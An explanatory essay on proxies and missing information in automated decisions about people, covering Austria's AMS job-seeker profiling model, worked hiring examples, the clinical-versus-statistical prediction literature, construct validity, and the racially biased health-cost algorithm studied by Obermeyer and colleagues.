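# Proxy measures and missing information in automated decisions about people

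## What a decision system knows about a person

An automated decision system uses recorded data about a person to make a decision or to recommend one to the official who decides. Schools use such systems to grade essays, employers to filter résumés, and public agencies to decide who receives a benefit. The *record* is the data the system holds about the person when it makes the decision or recommendation. The *target* is the quality or fact that the decision is really about, such as whether an applicant would be a good employee or whether a claimant lives in the country. *Missing information* is anything relevant to the case that is not in the record, whether or not a human could have found it out.

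The target itself is often missing. No database records whether a stranger will be a good employee, so an employer uses a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the target. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives performance review scores as a common choice and notes that the data then inherit any bias in the managers' reviews. Researchers call the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is supposed to capture its construct validity. Lawyers also call a fact a proxy when it stands in for a protected trait such as race, as a postcode may. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) distinguishes that relation from the one between a fact and the target.

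*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a later chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes several ways that institutions automate decisions. Software can apply rules that officials wrote by hand, such as a minimum qualification for a post. It can imitate people's past judgements, as essay-grading programs do. Or it can learn from past data to predict an outcome, and the decision is then based on that prediction. Facts can be missing in all of these cases, but the effect is easiest to see with prediction, because the output is a number that one can compare with what happened.

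### From an event to a decision

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, commissioned a statistical model to help it decide how much support to give each unemployed client. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model works.

Suppose a hotel worker loses her job and registers with the service. This event creates a record, a file containing some facts about her. The model uses thirteen characteristics from the record as inputs, called *features*, including her age, gender, education, health impairments, childcare duties, occupation, recent spells of unemployment and the type of region she lives in. It groups her with past clients who had the same combination of features and looks up what share of them found work. That share is her *score*, the number a system gives a person, usually an estimated chance of some outcome. If the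 group is too small, the model drops features one at a time until the group has enough people, so the score for a client with an unusual history is based on fewer facts about her.

Cutoffs then sort clients into three groups. A client with at least a 66% chance of three months' unsubsidised work within the next seven months goes into the high group. A client with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years goes into the low group, and everybody else goes into the middle group. The AMS planned to concentrate counselling, costly training and employment programmes on the middle group, to offer the low group cheaper outside counselling, and to leave the high group largely to find work unaided. Caseworkers would make the final decision, with the score as a second opinion. A caseworker in this role is a *reviewer*, a person who checks, confirms or changes the output in an individual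 case. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an *override*.

The service tested the model and planned to introduce it nationwide in 2020. Eppel and colleagues report that it was still not in use as of January 2025 because the data protection authority had raised concerns.

### Where facts drop out

Software accepts evidence only where it has a field for it, so a claimant whose circumstances the designers did not foresee has nowhere to enter them. The thirteen Austrian characteristics include nothing on whether suitable jobs are within reach by car or bus, or on a client's psychological state, although Eppel and colleagues cite research in favour of taking more account of both in profiling. The designers did add a rule for one missing fact, which puts a client who already has a job offer in the high group whatever the score. A system can also leave out of its calculation a fact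 that is on file. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), a study of the system's documents, the model counted care obligations only for women. The head of the AMS defended this by saying that such duties had little measurable effect on men's job prospects. That may be true of men on average, but the model still misses any father whose duties do keep him from working.

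Other facts enter the record wrongly or too late. A loan applicant who talks to a bank officer can point out an error in her credit file, while an applicant who fills in an online form may have no way to do so. A record can also be out of date without anyone having made a mistake. The Austrian model recalculates its scores every month, but a client who has recovered from an illness won't benefit until somebody updates the file.

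An accurate entry can still mislead. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that determined who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor entered that one person had none, which was literally correct because the person was an amputee. Someone who had been in the room would have seen the amputation as a reason for more care.

Even with a complete and correct record, someone has to choose a proxy. The Austrian score estimates who will find work, but the AMS had to decide where its money would do the most good, so even an excellent forecast could have sent the money to the wrong people. The AMS assumed that people with poor prospects would gain less from support than people with middling ones. Eppel and colleagues checked this by reconstructing the scores of people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before any score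 could affect their treatment, and estimating how each type of programme affected them. Wage subsidies and publicly created jobs raised later employment more in the low group than in the middle one. The results for training were less clear, but they did not generally support the planned shift in funding either.

### The gap in the résumé

A hypothetical example shows the effect of a single missing fact. Of 1,000 people who apply for a job, 200 have a two-year gap in their résumés. Of these, 120 were caring for a relative, and 70% of them would succeed in the job. The other 80 had lost their last job because of poor work, and 20% of them would succeed. The record includes the gap but not the reason for it.

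Of the 200 applicants, 100 would succeed: 84 carers and 16 who were dismissed. A system trained on similar past applicants therefore gives all of them a score of 50%. (This sets aside selective labels, the problem that an employer learns outcomes only for the people it hired.) The score is *calibrated*, which means that about half of the people who receive 50% turn out to have the outcome. But it doesn't match any individual applicant's chance of success, which someone who knew the reasons would put at 70% for a carer and 20% for someone who was dismissed.

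If the employer rejects everyone who scores below 60%, all 200 people with a gap are rejected, including the 100 who would have succeeded, 84 of them carers. More data of the same kind would not change this, since using a million past résumés instead of a few thousand would only make the 50% estimate for people with a gap more precise. Adding a column that gives the reason for the gap would reduce mistaken decisions about the group from 100 to 52. The employer would accept the 120 carers, of whom 84 would succeed and 36 would fail, and reject the 80 others, of whom 16 would have succeeded. A reviewer could in principle do the same by asking each applicant for the reason, provided that she judged the answers well enough.

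*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical version, in which a calibrated classifier assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients, although everyone in one half has cancer and only 20% of the other half do. The paper divides a model's expected error into three parts. Calibration loss arises when scores are too high or too low on average. Grouping loss arises when people whose records imply different chances receive the same score. Irreducible loss is the error that would remain even with the best possible model. The paper introduces a way to estimate a minimum for the grouping loss by sorting people with the same score into groups by their features and checking whether outcomes differ between the groups.

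That test detects when a model fails to use information in its own record, but it would detect no problem with the résumé system. If the record contains only the gap, the chance of success given the record is 50% for each of the 200. The calibration loss and the grouping loss are therefore both zero, and the whole error counts as irreducible. This means only that the error can't be reduced using the columns in the table. An auditor who has only those columns cannot discover that a fact is missing, let alone which one.

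Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that an individual's estimated risk is the rate of the event among people with the same values on the chosen predictors. Everyone belongs to indefinitely many such groups. The carer is a person with a gap, a person with a gap due to caring, and perhaps a carer with ten years' experience in the trade, and each group has a different rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. On this view, 70% is a group rate, just as 50% is, rather than the carer's true chance. The reason to prefer 70% is that it comes from a group more like her in a respect that matters to the job.

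Barreñada and colleagues also measured how much a score can change while the available facts stay the same. They trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the training sample, the statistical method, the hospital that supplied the data and the way some predictors were measured, and applied all the models to the same 100 patients. When only the sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training cases and 4 points with 10,000. When all four varied, the span was 39 points even with 10,000 cases. At a 10% risk threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a given patient. The larger training sets were synthetic, modelled on real patients, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. But the models performed well on the usual tests, and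 all used the same six predictors, so any uncertainty from facts outside those six would be additional. The researchers argue that a model can improve results across a population even if its estimate for any one patient is unreliable.

### What knowing the reason is worth

We can use the variance of the outcome to measure how much of the uncertainty about the 200 applicants comes from the missing fact. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is the chance of success times the chance of failure. For the whole group, that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

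For someone who knows the reasons, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 among the carers and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 among the dismissed. Carers make up 60% of the group, so the average variance is 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.19. Knowing the reason for the gap therefore reduces the variance by 0.06, from 0.25 to 0.19. This reduction equals the weighted average of the two success rates' squared distances from 50%: 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06.

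The general rule is the law of total variance. Let Y be the outcome and X the record, and let Z be the facts that influence the outcome but are unavailable to the model, a notation that Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, use. Then

Var(Y | X) = E[Var(Y | X, Z) | X] + Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X).

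In words, the uncertainty about a person given the record equals the average uncertainty that would remain after learning the missing facts, plus the spread in the predictions those facts would produce. In the example, 0.25 = 0.19 + 0.06. Machine-learning researchers apply the same law with a different Z. In *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026), Z indexes rival hypotheses about how the data arise, and the last term is the uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. More examples of the same kind can reduce that uncertainty, but not the 0.06, which only a new kind of fact can remove.

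The last term is never negative, so on average context lowers the uncertainty or leaves it unchanged. But roughly three-quarters of the variance remains even when the employer knows exactly why each applicant was out of work.

Humans often have some of Z. Workers on a child-abuse hotline hear the caller, while the model that assists them has only administrative data, and a doctor can talk to the patient. But *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows that a person with this extra information can still predict less accurately than an algorithm without it. In the paper's example, the outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity, a private quantity that only the expert can observe, and noise. The expert registers only whether each quantity is positive or negative, and adds some noise of her own. Her forecasts then contain information that no algorithm trained on the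 record could have, yet under some distributions the algorithm is considerably more accurate.

People draw five different conclusions from this problem. Defenders of statistical prediction hold that a formula applied in the same way to every record makes fewer mistakes than people do, even people who know more about the case. Critics of measurement think the main fault is choosing a proxy that differs from the target, which better prediction cannot fix. Others cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the target once institutions use it to reward or select. They expect even a good proxy to become less accurate as people adapt to it. Advocates of human review want a person to supply what the record lacks, but reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking. Still others object on moral grounds that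 an institution owes each person a judgement about her own case, however accurate the statistics on people like her are.

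## The view that records, used consistently, beat human judgement

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for deciding by formula in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In statistical prediction, which later writers also call mechanical or actuarial, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table gives the forecast, and anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Parole is a standard example of a decision that can be made by either method. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how the parole board in Pennsylvania considers offenders with a maximum sentence of two years or more once they have served half of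 it.

Meehl distinguished between ways of combining facts, whatever kind of facts they are. A psychiatrist can judge test scores by overall impression, and a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. People who hold this view claim that simple arithmetic combines facts better than people do. They can claim this without believing that files contain everything worth knowing.

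Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the evidence back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided.

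A 1943 study by Sarbin bears more directly on missing information. He compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors had both of these, along with notes from a preliminary interview, further test results, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed each student themselves. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and significantly less accurate for men.

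For his book, Meehl found about 20 studies comparing a formula with human judgement. The formula did at least as well as the people in all of them, after later work corrected the statistics of one study that he had counted in the clinicians' favour.

### Why a simple formula wins

People who judge the same case often disagree. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this variation noise, and their book *Noise* (2021) collects examples. In one study, 208 criminal judges read the same 16 invented cases and all agreed on whether to imprison the offender in only three. In one case the average recommended sentence was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15. When underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same invented customers, the premiums typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as most of the underwriters and their executives expected.

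Noise adds to error in the same way as bias. When many people judge the same case, their average squared error equals the square of the bias (how far their average judgement is from the truth) plus the square of the noise (the standard deviation of their judgements). Suppose caseworkers overestimate a claimant's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points on average, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their average squared error is 100 + 100 = 200. A formula that always gave their average estimate would have the same bias but no noise, so its squared error would be 100.

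This argument supports consistency within one institution but does not settle which formula the institution should use. A hospital that adopts one of the ovarian tumour models described earlier will give patients with identical records the same result, but that result still depends on which model the hospital adopted.

Some of what looks like noise could also be insight, because a judge who reacts differently to particular features of a case may have noticed something real that the others overlooked. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish this variation from the kind that arises when some judges are harsher than others across the board, and they think it is usually larger. Goldberg tested a version of this idea in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had rated personality-test profiles as psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's own ratings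 from the test scores. Judged against the actual psychiatric diagnoses, all 29 equations were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Grove and Meehl explain that clinicians apply their own weights inconsistently, while the equation applies them the same way every time. Any insight behind the clinicians' departures from their usual weighting therefore improved accuracy less than the inconsistency reduced it. The equation's advantage is small, but Grove and Meehl report that it has appeared in 15 studies.

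Robyn Dawes, working with Bernard Corrigan in the 1970s, found that a formula giving every fact equal weight predicts nearly as well as one with weights fitted to data. Neumann (2021) gives an example of such a formula for selecting people, which adds up a test score, a grade and an interview rating.

A calculation with just the test score and the grade shows why this works. Put both on a common scale, so that each has a variance of 1, and suppose that the correlation between them is 0.5 and that the best formula gives the test twice the weight of the grade. The correlation between the best total, 2T + G, and the equal-weight total, T + G, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

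4.5 / √(7 × 3) ≈ 0.98.

The two totals therefore put applicants in almost the same order. If the best total has a correlation of 0.50 with later performance, the equal-weight total has a correlation of 0.49. The loss is larger when the facts are less closely related or the best weights are very unequal. Defenders of formulas still need experts, mainly to choose the relevant facts and say whether each one counts for or against a person. Burgess, for instance, relied on expert opinion for this.

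Practice may not improve professionals' judgement, because many seldom learn how their cases turned out. A caseworker who refuses a claim may never hear of the claimant again. Even good feedback may not be enough. In Goldberg's 1965 study, judges learned immediately whether each of 861 judgements was right, but they still did much worse than a formula that weighted four test scores equally.

Vivid impressions can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped to assess candidates for officer training by watching them tackle a group task on an obstacle field. He and his colleagues saw about an hour of behaviour in an artificial situation, but it fitted a coherent story, and they formed clear views about who was a leader. Reports from the training school later showed that their forecasts were only slightly better than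 guesses, yet they judged the next group just as confidently. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue from findings like these that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and follow a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old to work out.

### The evidence from meta-analyses

The broadest test is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. It covers 136 studies, published in English since the 1920s, that compared at least one human prediction with at least one mechanical prediction about health or human behaviour. These studies contain 617 separate comparisons, with outcomes ranging from medical diagnoses to parole violations and success in training or at work.

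Grove and Meehl explain that the researchers converted every result to a common scale and took the median difference between human and formula as each study's result. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference was at least 0.1 on that scale, roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the people and 64 were about equal. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and colleagues report that the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on how the data are analysed, and the count of 64 is the top of that range.

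Half the studies were therefore ties, so the overall finding is that people rarely beat formulas but often match them. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. The lower cost is a good reason for an agency to automate, but in a tie the people being judged don't get more accurate decisions. The researchers also hoped to find fields in which human judgement was better, but found none. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, and neither experience nor professional training made much difference.

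In 2013, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues carried out a narrower meta-analysis, covering hiring and academic admissions. According to the abstract, which Decision Science News reprinted, predictions were less accurate when people combined the information in their heads, even when those people were experts who knew the job and the organisation. For job performance, combining the information mechanically improved validity, the correlation between the prediction and later performance, by more than 50%. A 50% improvement would, for example, raise a correlation from 0.30 to 0.45. The prediction would then account for about 20% of the variance in performance instead of 9%, so either method would leave most of the differences between employees unexplained.

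Interviews are the most familiar way to learn what a file omits, but they can make predictions worse. Dana, Dawes and Peterson found in 2013 that an unstructured interview, in which the interviewer asks whatever seems useful, reduced the accuracy of predictions of students' grades. Sarbin's counsellors, by contrast, had done no worse than the equation for half of the students. On this view, an interview does harm when the impression it leaves causes the interviewer to neglect better evidence, such as past grades.

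Many employers still trust their own impressions. In *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, Highhouse attributes this partly to a belief that job performance can be predicted almost perfectly. Someone who believes this will see a formula's errors as a reason to reject it, even if an interviewer would make more errors.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known counterexample. A formula uses a professor's age, occupation and habits to calculate an 84% chance that he will go to the cinema on Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Sticking with the formula would be absurd.

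The example shows that a decisive fact can be missing from the record, perhaps because it is so rare that nobody thought to include it. Grove and Meehl also accept that many such facts, each rare, could together affect a sizeable group of people. The amputee whose form recorded no foot problems was affected by a missing fact of this kind.

Meehl thought that people too often believe they have found an exception as clear as the broken leg. The professor's cast is easy to see, and everyone knows it will keep him from going out. When a parole board thinks a prisoner has changed, it is much less certain that he has, and even less certain that the change will keep him from reoffending. People who make such exceptions also tend to remember the ones that worked.

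Suppose a formula is right in 70% of cases and a reviewer overrides it in 100 of them, where each case has two possible answers. If she chooses those cases no better than chance, she corrects 30 mistakes and turns 70 right answers into wrong ones. Overriding starts to pay when more than half of the cases she picks are ones the formula got wrong. If the two kinds of mistake differ in seriousness, the condition becomes

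q > L / (L + G),

where q is the share of her overrides that are right, G is the benefit of correcting a mistake and L is the harm of spoiling a correct answer. If failing to visit a child in danger is nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a decision to visit against the formula's advice pays when it is right more than 10% of the time. An agency can, of course, build the same costs into the formula's cutoff.

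The higher the probability a formula gives, the stronger a new fact must be to overturn its prediction. An 84% chance that the professor will go means odds of 5.25 to 1. To make him more likely to stay at home, a new fact must be more than 5.25 times as common on evenings when he stays in as on evenings when he goes out. A hip cast easily meets that test. A headache that is only twice as common on evenings when he stays in leaves a 72% chance that he goes. Evidence is also weaker when people may misread it. If a colleague thinks he looks ill on 40% of the evenings when he stays in, but also on 10% of those when he goes out, there is still a 57% chance that he goes when she thinks he looks ill.

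Applicants with a gap in their résumés are a much easier case for a reviewer, because the formula gave all of them a score of 50%. Rejecting all 200 produced 100 mistakes. A reviewer who could tell carers from people dismissed for poor work only 75% of the time, and accepted those she took for carers, would make 76 mistakes. Almost any reliable information about the reason for the gap helps when the score is 50%, whereas a score of 95% would leave her much less room for improvement.

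Grove and Meehl also argue from the comparative studies that people tend to be wrong when they disagree with a formula. A person and a formula are equally accurate in the cases where they agree, so people would be more accurate overall if they were usually right in the cases where they disagree. The studies show that people are not more accurate overall.

The argument is sound for disagreements as a whole, but it doesn't show that deliberate exceptions fail. As Grove and Meehl point out, most disagreements may come from people weighing ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Those errors could hide a smaller number of well-judged exceptions, and a ban on exceptions would then make people's results even worse. They advise following the formula in general and setting a high threshold for departing from it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested deliberate exceptions directly, though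 researchers have since examined overrides in live systems.

Kahneman's advice on when to trust an expert's intuition helps identify reviewers who might meet that threshold. He asks whether the environment is regular enough to predict from the available evidence, and whether the expert has had a proper chance to learn its regularities. He thinks diagnosticians meet the first condition but stock pickers do not. A benefits officer who never hears what happened to rejected claimants would struggle to meet the second.

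### Were the comparisons fair?

Critics object that many of these comparisons gave the human and the formula the same information. A doctor judging from a chart can't use what she would have noticed at the bedside, so such a comparison tests only the part of her job that suits a formula.

Grove and Meehl report that in most studies comparing human judgement with a formula, the humans had all the information the formula had and more. The formula never had more information than the humans. This answers the claim that people did worse only because they had too little information. But the extra information may not have been useful, so the finding doesn't show how people would do with the facts that matter most in a given case.

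Later evidence shows that experts can know something useful that a formula lacks. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals can estimate the risk to such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which has nine inputs. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups, so that patients in each group had identical values on all nine inputs, and compared doctors' decisions to admit or discharge with what happened to the patients. On average, the doctors distinguished between higher-risk and lower-risk patients in the same group, which no formula limited to those nine inputs could do. But most groups had only a few patients, so it was hard to tell which patients would benefit most from a doctor's opinion.

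The same study found that risk scores were highly competitive with the doctors in overall accuracy, which fits the earlier point that extra information doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Defenders of formulas suggest asking the doctor for a rating and entering it as another input. Grove and Meehl explicitly allow this, and some early formulas relied heavily on such ratings. In 1941 Wittman published a scale that combined 30 ratings, many of them subjective psychiatric judgements, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists identified 52%.

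Under this proposal, people supply observations and the formula decides how much weight each one gets. This works best for facts that come up regularly, such as how ill a patient looks, because an agency can provide a field for them and later check whether the ratings predicted anything. Someone must still be able to override the formula in a genuine "broken leg" case, where a rare fact that the formula doesn't include clearly makes its prediction wrong.

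Critics also object that the studies judged both the formulas and the people against a proxy. If an admissions committee wants students who will contribute to a college, picking a generous student with average marks counts as an error in a comparison based on first-year grades. But a flawed outcome measure doesn't always favour the formula. In Wittman's study, the hospital's own therapy staff judged how well patients had done, which probably made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate, but the formula's predictions were still better.

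Grove and Meehl are impatient with professionals who say they aim to understand people rather than predict their behaviour. They argue that if understanding leads to better decisions, the results should be better. A committee that thinks grades are the wrong measure of success can name a better one, and researchers can repeat the comparison with it. This is a fair demand of people who claim a skill that nobody can check, but they can meet it only if someone has recorded the better measure. There may be no such record for a quality such as contribution to a college.

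## The view that systems predict the wrong thing

Critics of measurement argue that a system can combine the facts in a record flawlessly and still produce bad decisions, because its developers trained it to predict something other than what the decision is about. They question the demand that a committee name a better measure of success, because it assumes that someone can record one.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) borrows the term *construct* from the social sciences. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, using assumptions about how the two are related. Jacobs and Wallach argue that much of the unfairness in automated systems comes from a mismatch between a construct and the quantity that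 stands in for it. Developers overlook the mismatch because they treat the two as the same thing.

An employer who trains a system on supervisors' ratings assumes that a rating shows how good an employee is. Developers can check the system's predictions against ratings they held back from training. But as Guerdan, Wu and colleagues point out in *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), developers cannot check the assumption this way, because the data does not record how good each employee actually is.

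A hiring model that predicts supervisors' ratings can become more accurate and yet worse at comparing applicants. Suppose part-time and full-time staff do equally good work, but supervisors see less of the part-timers and give them an average rating of 6 out of 10 instead of 7. Half of all applicants want part-time hours. A model that ignores hours predicts an average of 6.5 for both groups, which is half a point too high for part-timers and half a point too low for full-timers. If the developers add a column for preferred hours, the average prediction matches the average rating in each group, and the usual tests show an improvement. But the model now scores full-time applicants an average of one point higher than part-time applicants who would do equally good work.

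Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that other researchers devised for child-welfare tools. The test is to imagine a system that predicts the proxy perfectly and list the worries that remain. If the proxy is supervisors' ratings, every worry about the supervisors would remain.

### Does a supervisor's rating measure a good employee?

Researchers judge construct validity from several kinds of evidence, and no single kind is enough. The weakest is *face validity*, which means the results look plausible. If the mechanic everyone in the workshop asks for help has the lowest rating, something is wrong with the ratings. Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that passing this check is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

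To have *content validity*, a rating should reflect everything that makes someone a good employee and nothing else. A supervisor who knows about sales and lateness, but not about the hours someone spends training newcomers, will give an incomplete rating. The employer also has to define "good", since a manager who wants steady staff needs a different rating from one who wants inventive staff.

If colleagues and customers rate the same people highly, the rating has some *convergent validity*, or agreement with other measures of the same quality. This agreement is reassuring only if the measures don't share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Its makers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools built on arrests, even if arrests are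 a poor guide to crime. Similarly, two supervisors' ratings would agree if both supervisors liked the same sort of person.

*Discriminant validity* requires that a measure not capture some other quality by mistake. Ratings that depend on how often the supervisor sees someone, as in the part-time example, fail this test. Some correlation is acceptable if the two qualities are related, so the analyst has to decide how much to expect.

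Finally, a rating has *predictive validity* if it forecasts related outcomes that played no part in it. For example, highly rated staff might make fewer mistakes the following year or keep more clients. The usual accuracy check, by contrast, shows only that a system can reproduce more ratings of the same kind. Coston and colleagues describe a favourable result for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home. Children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later, which gives some support to using removal as a proxy for harm.

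### How past decisions distort the outcome

Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of error in the outcomes that systems predict. Measurement error, the mismatch between proxy and target, can occur in any task. The other four arise when past decisions affected what happened to people or what anyone recorded about them.

*Intervention effects* occur when a decision changes the outcome. If a school tutors pupils who seem likely to fail, many may pass. A system trained on the results will then underestimate the risk for similar pupils, and the school may withdraw tutoring from those who gain most from it. *Selective labels*, which the résumé example set aside, also affect a bank that sees repayments only from applicants who received a loan. *Selection bias* arises when earlier decision-makers favoured some kinds of people, so the data contain too many of them and too few of others. *Confounding*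 arises when an unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and the outcome.

These errors can combine, as in the example of the 200 applicants with a gap in their résumés, of whom 120 were carers and 80 had been dismissed for poor work. Suppose managers used to interview such applicants, usually discovered the reason for the gap, and hired 90 of the carers and 10 of the others. At the same success rates as before (70% and 20%), 63 carers and 2 others succeed, or 65% of the 100 employees. Of the 100 people turned away, 21 carers and 14 others, or 35%, would have succeeded, but the employer never learns this.

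A system trained on the employees' results gives every applicant with a gap a score of 65%, although only 50% of the whole group would succeed. With a cutoff of 60%, the employer would accept all 200, including the 100 who would fail. Testing the system on other past employees would not reveal the problem, because they came through the same interviews. The 65% partly reflects what the managers learned by asking. The score would stay at 65% even if the employer dropped the interviews to save time and lost that knowledge.

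If the managers had hired 100 of the 200 at random, about half would have succeeded and the score would have been right. Employers can collect such data, and some hiring systems deliberately select unfamiliar candidates, but a court could hardly release defendants at random to improve its data.

### Health spending in place of health

The best-known demonstration of the measurement problem comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to a commercial algorithm's inputs and scores, and to the outcome its makers had chosen to predict. Outside researchers seldom have such access.

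Health systems use the algorithm to find patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

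Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Yet the algorithm was good at predicting the cost of a patient's care, which is what its makers had trained it to predict. The score was well calibrated for both groups, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But Black patients had costs that were $1,801 a year lower on average than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for the gap, including difficulty with transport or childcare, distrust of the health system and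 the way doctors treat Black patients. They conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

To find out how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Among patients with risk scores at or above the 97th percentile, 14.1% were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-scoring patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the total-cost model. Otherwise the three models predicted one another's outcomes about equally well, and an ordinary accuracy check would have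 given little reason to prefer any of them.

In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, so the 46.5% is a better measure of the size of the problem than of what a new model would achieve.

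Doctors corrected little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of health conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Doctors can diagnose only the patients they see, so the count probably understates illness among people who receive less care. The true gap may therefore be larger than the study found. The comparison of scores did not test the hospital's assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme.

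### Teachers' scores in Houston

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district used pupils' test results to decide which teachers to keep. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the system. A private company, SAS, compared the average improvement of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which indicates how much the estimate could vary by chance. A result of 2 or more earned the highest of five ratings, and a result below −2 earned the lowest.

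Because each teacher's difference from the average was divided by its standard error, a bigger improvement did not always earn a better rating. Suppose one teacher's pupils improve by 2 points more than average, with a standard error of 1. Her result is 2, which earns the top rating. If a colleague's pupils improve by 4 points more than average, with a standard error of 4, his result is only 1, which earns the rating below. The result shows how confident a statistician can be that a teacher differs from the average, rather than how large the difference is.

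The estimate of improvement also depended on strong assumptions. According to Jacobs and Wallach, one of the SAS models treats a pupil's score as the average for the grade plus the effects of current and past teachers, weighted by each teacher's share of the teaching, plus random error. A pupil's illness or a parent's lost job can enter the model only as part of that error. The National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS* reports that the teachers also objected that the tests did not match the curriculum, a complaint about content validity.

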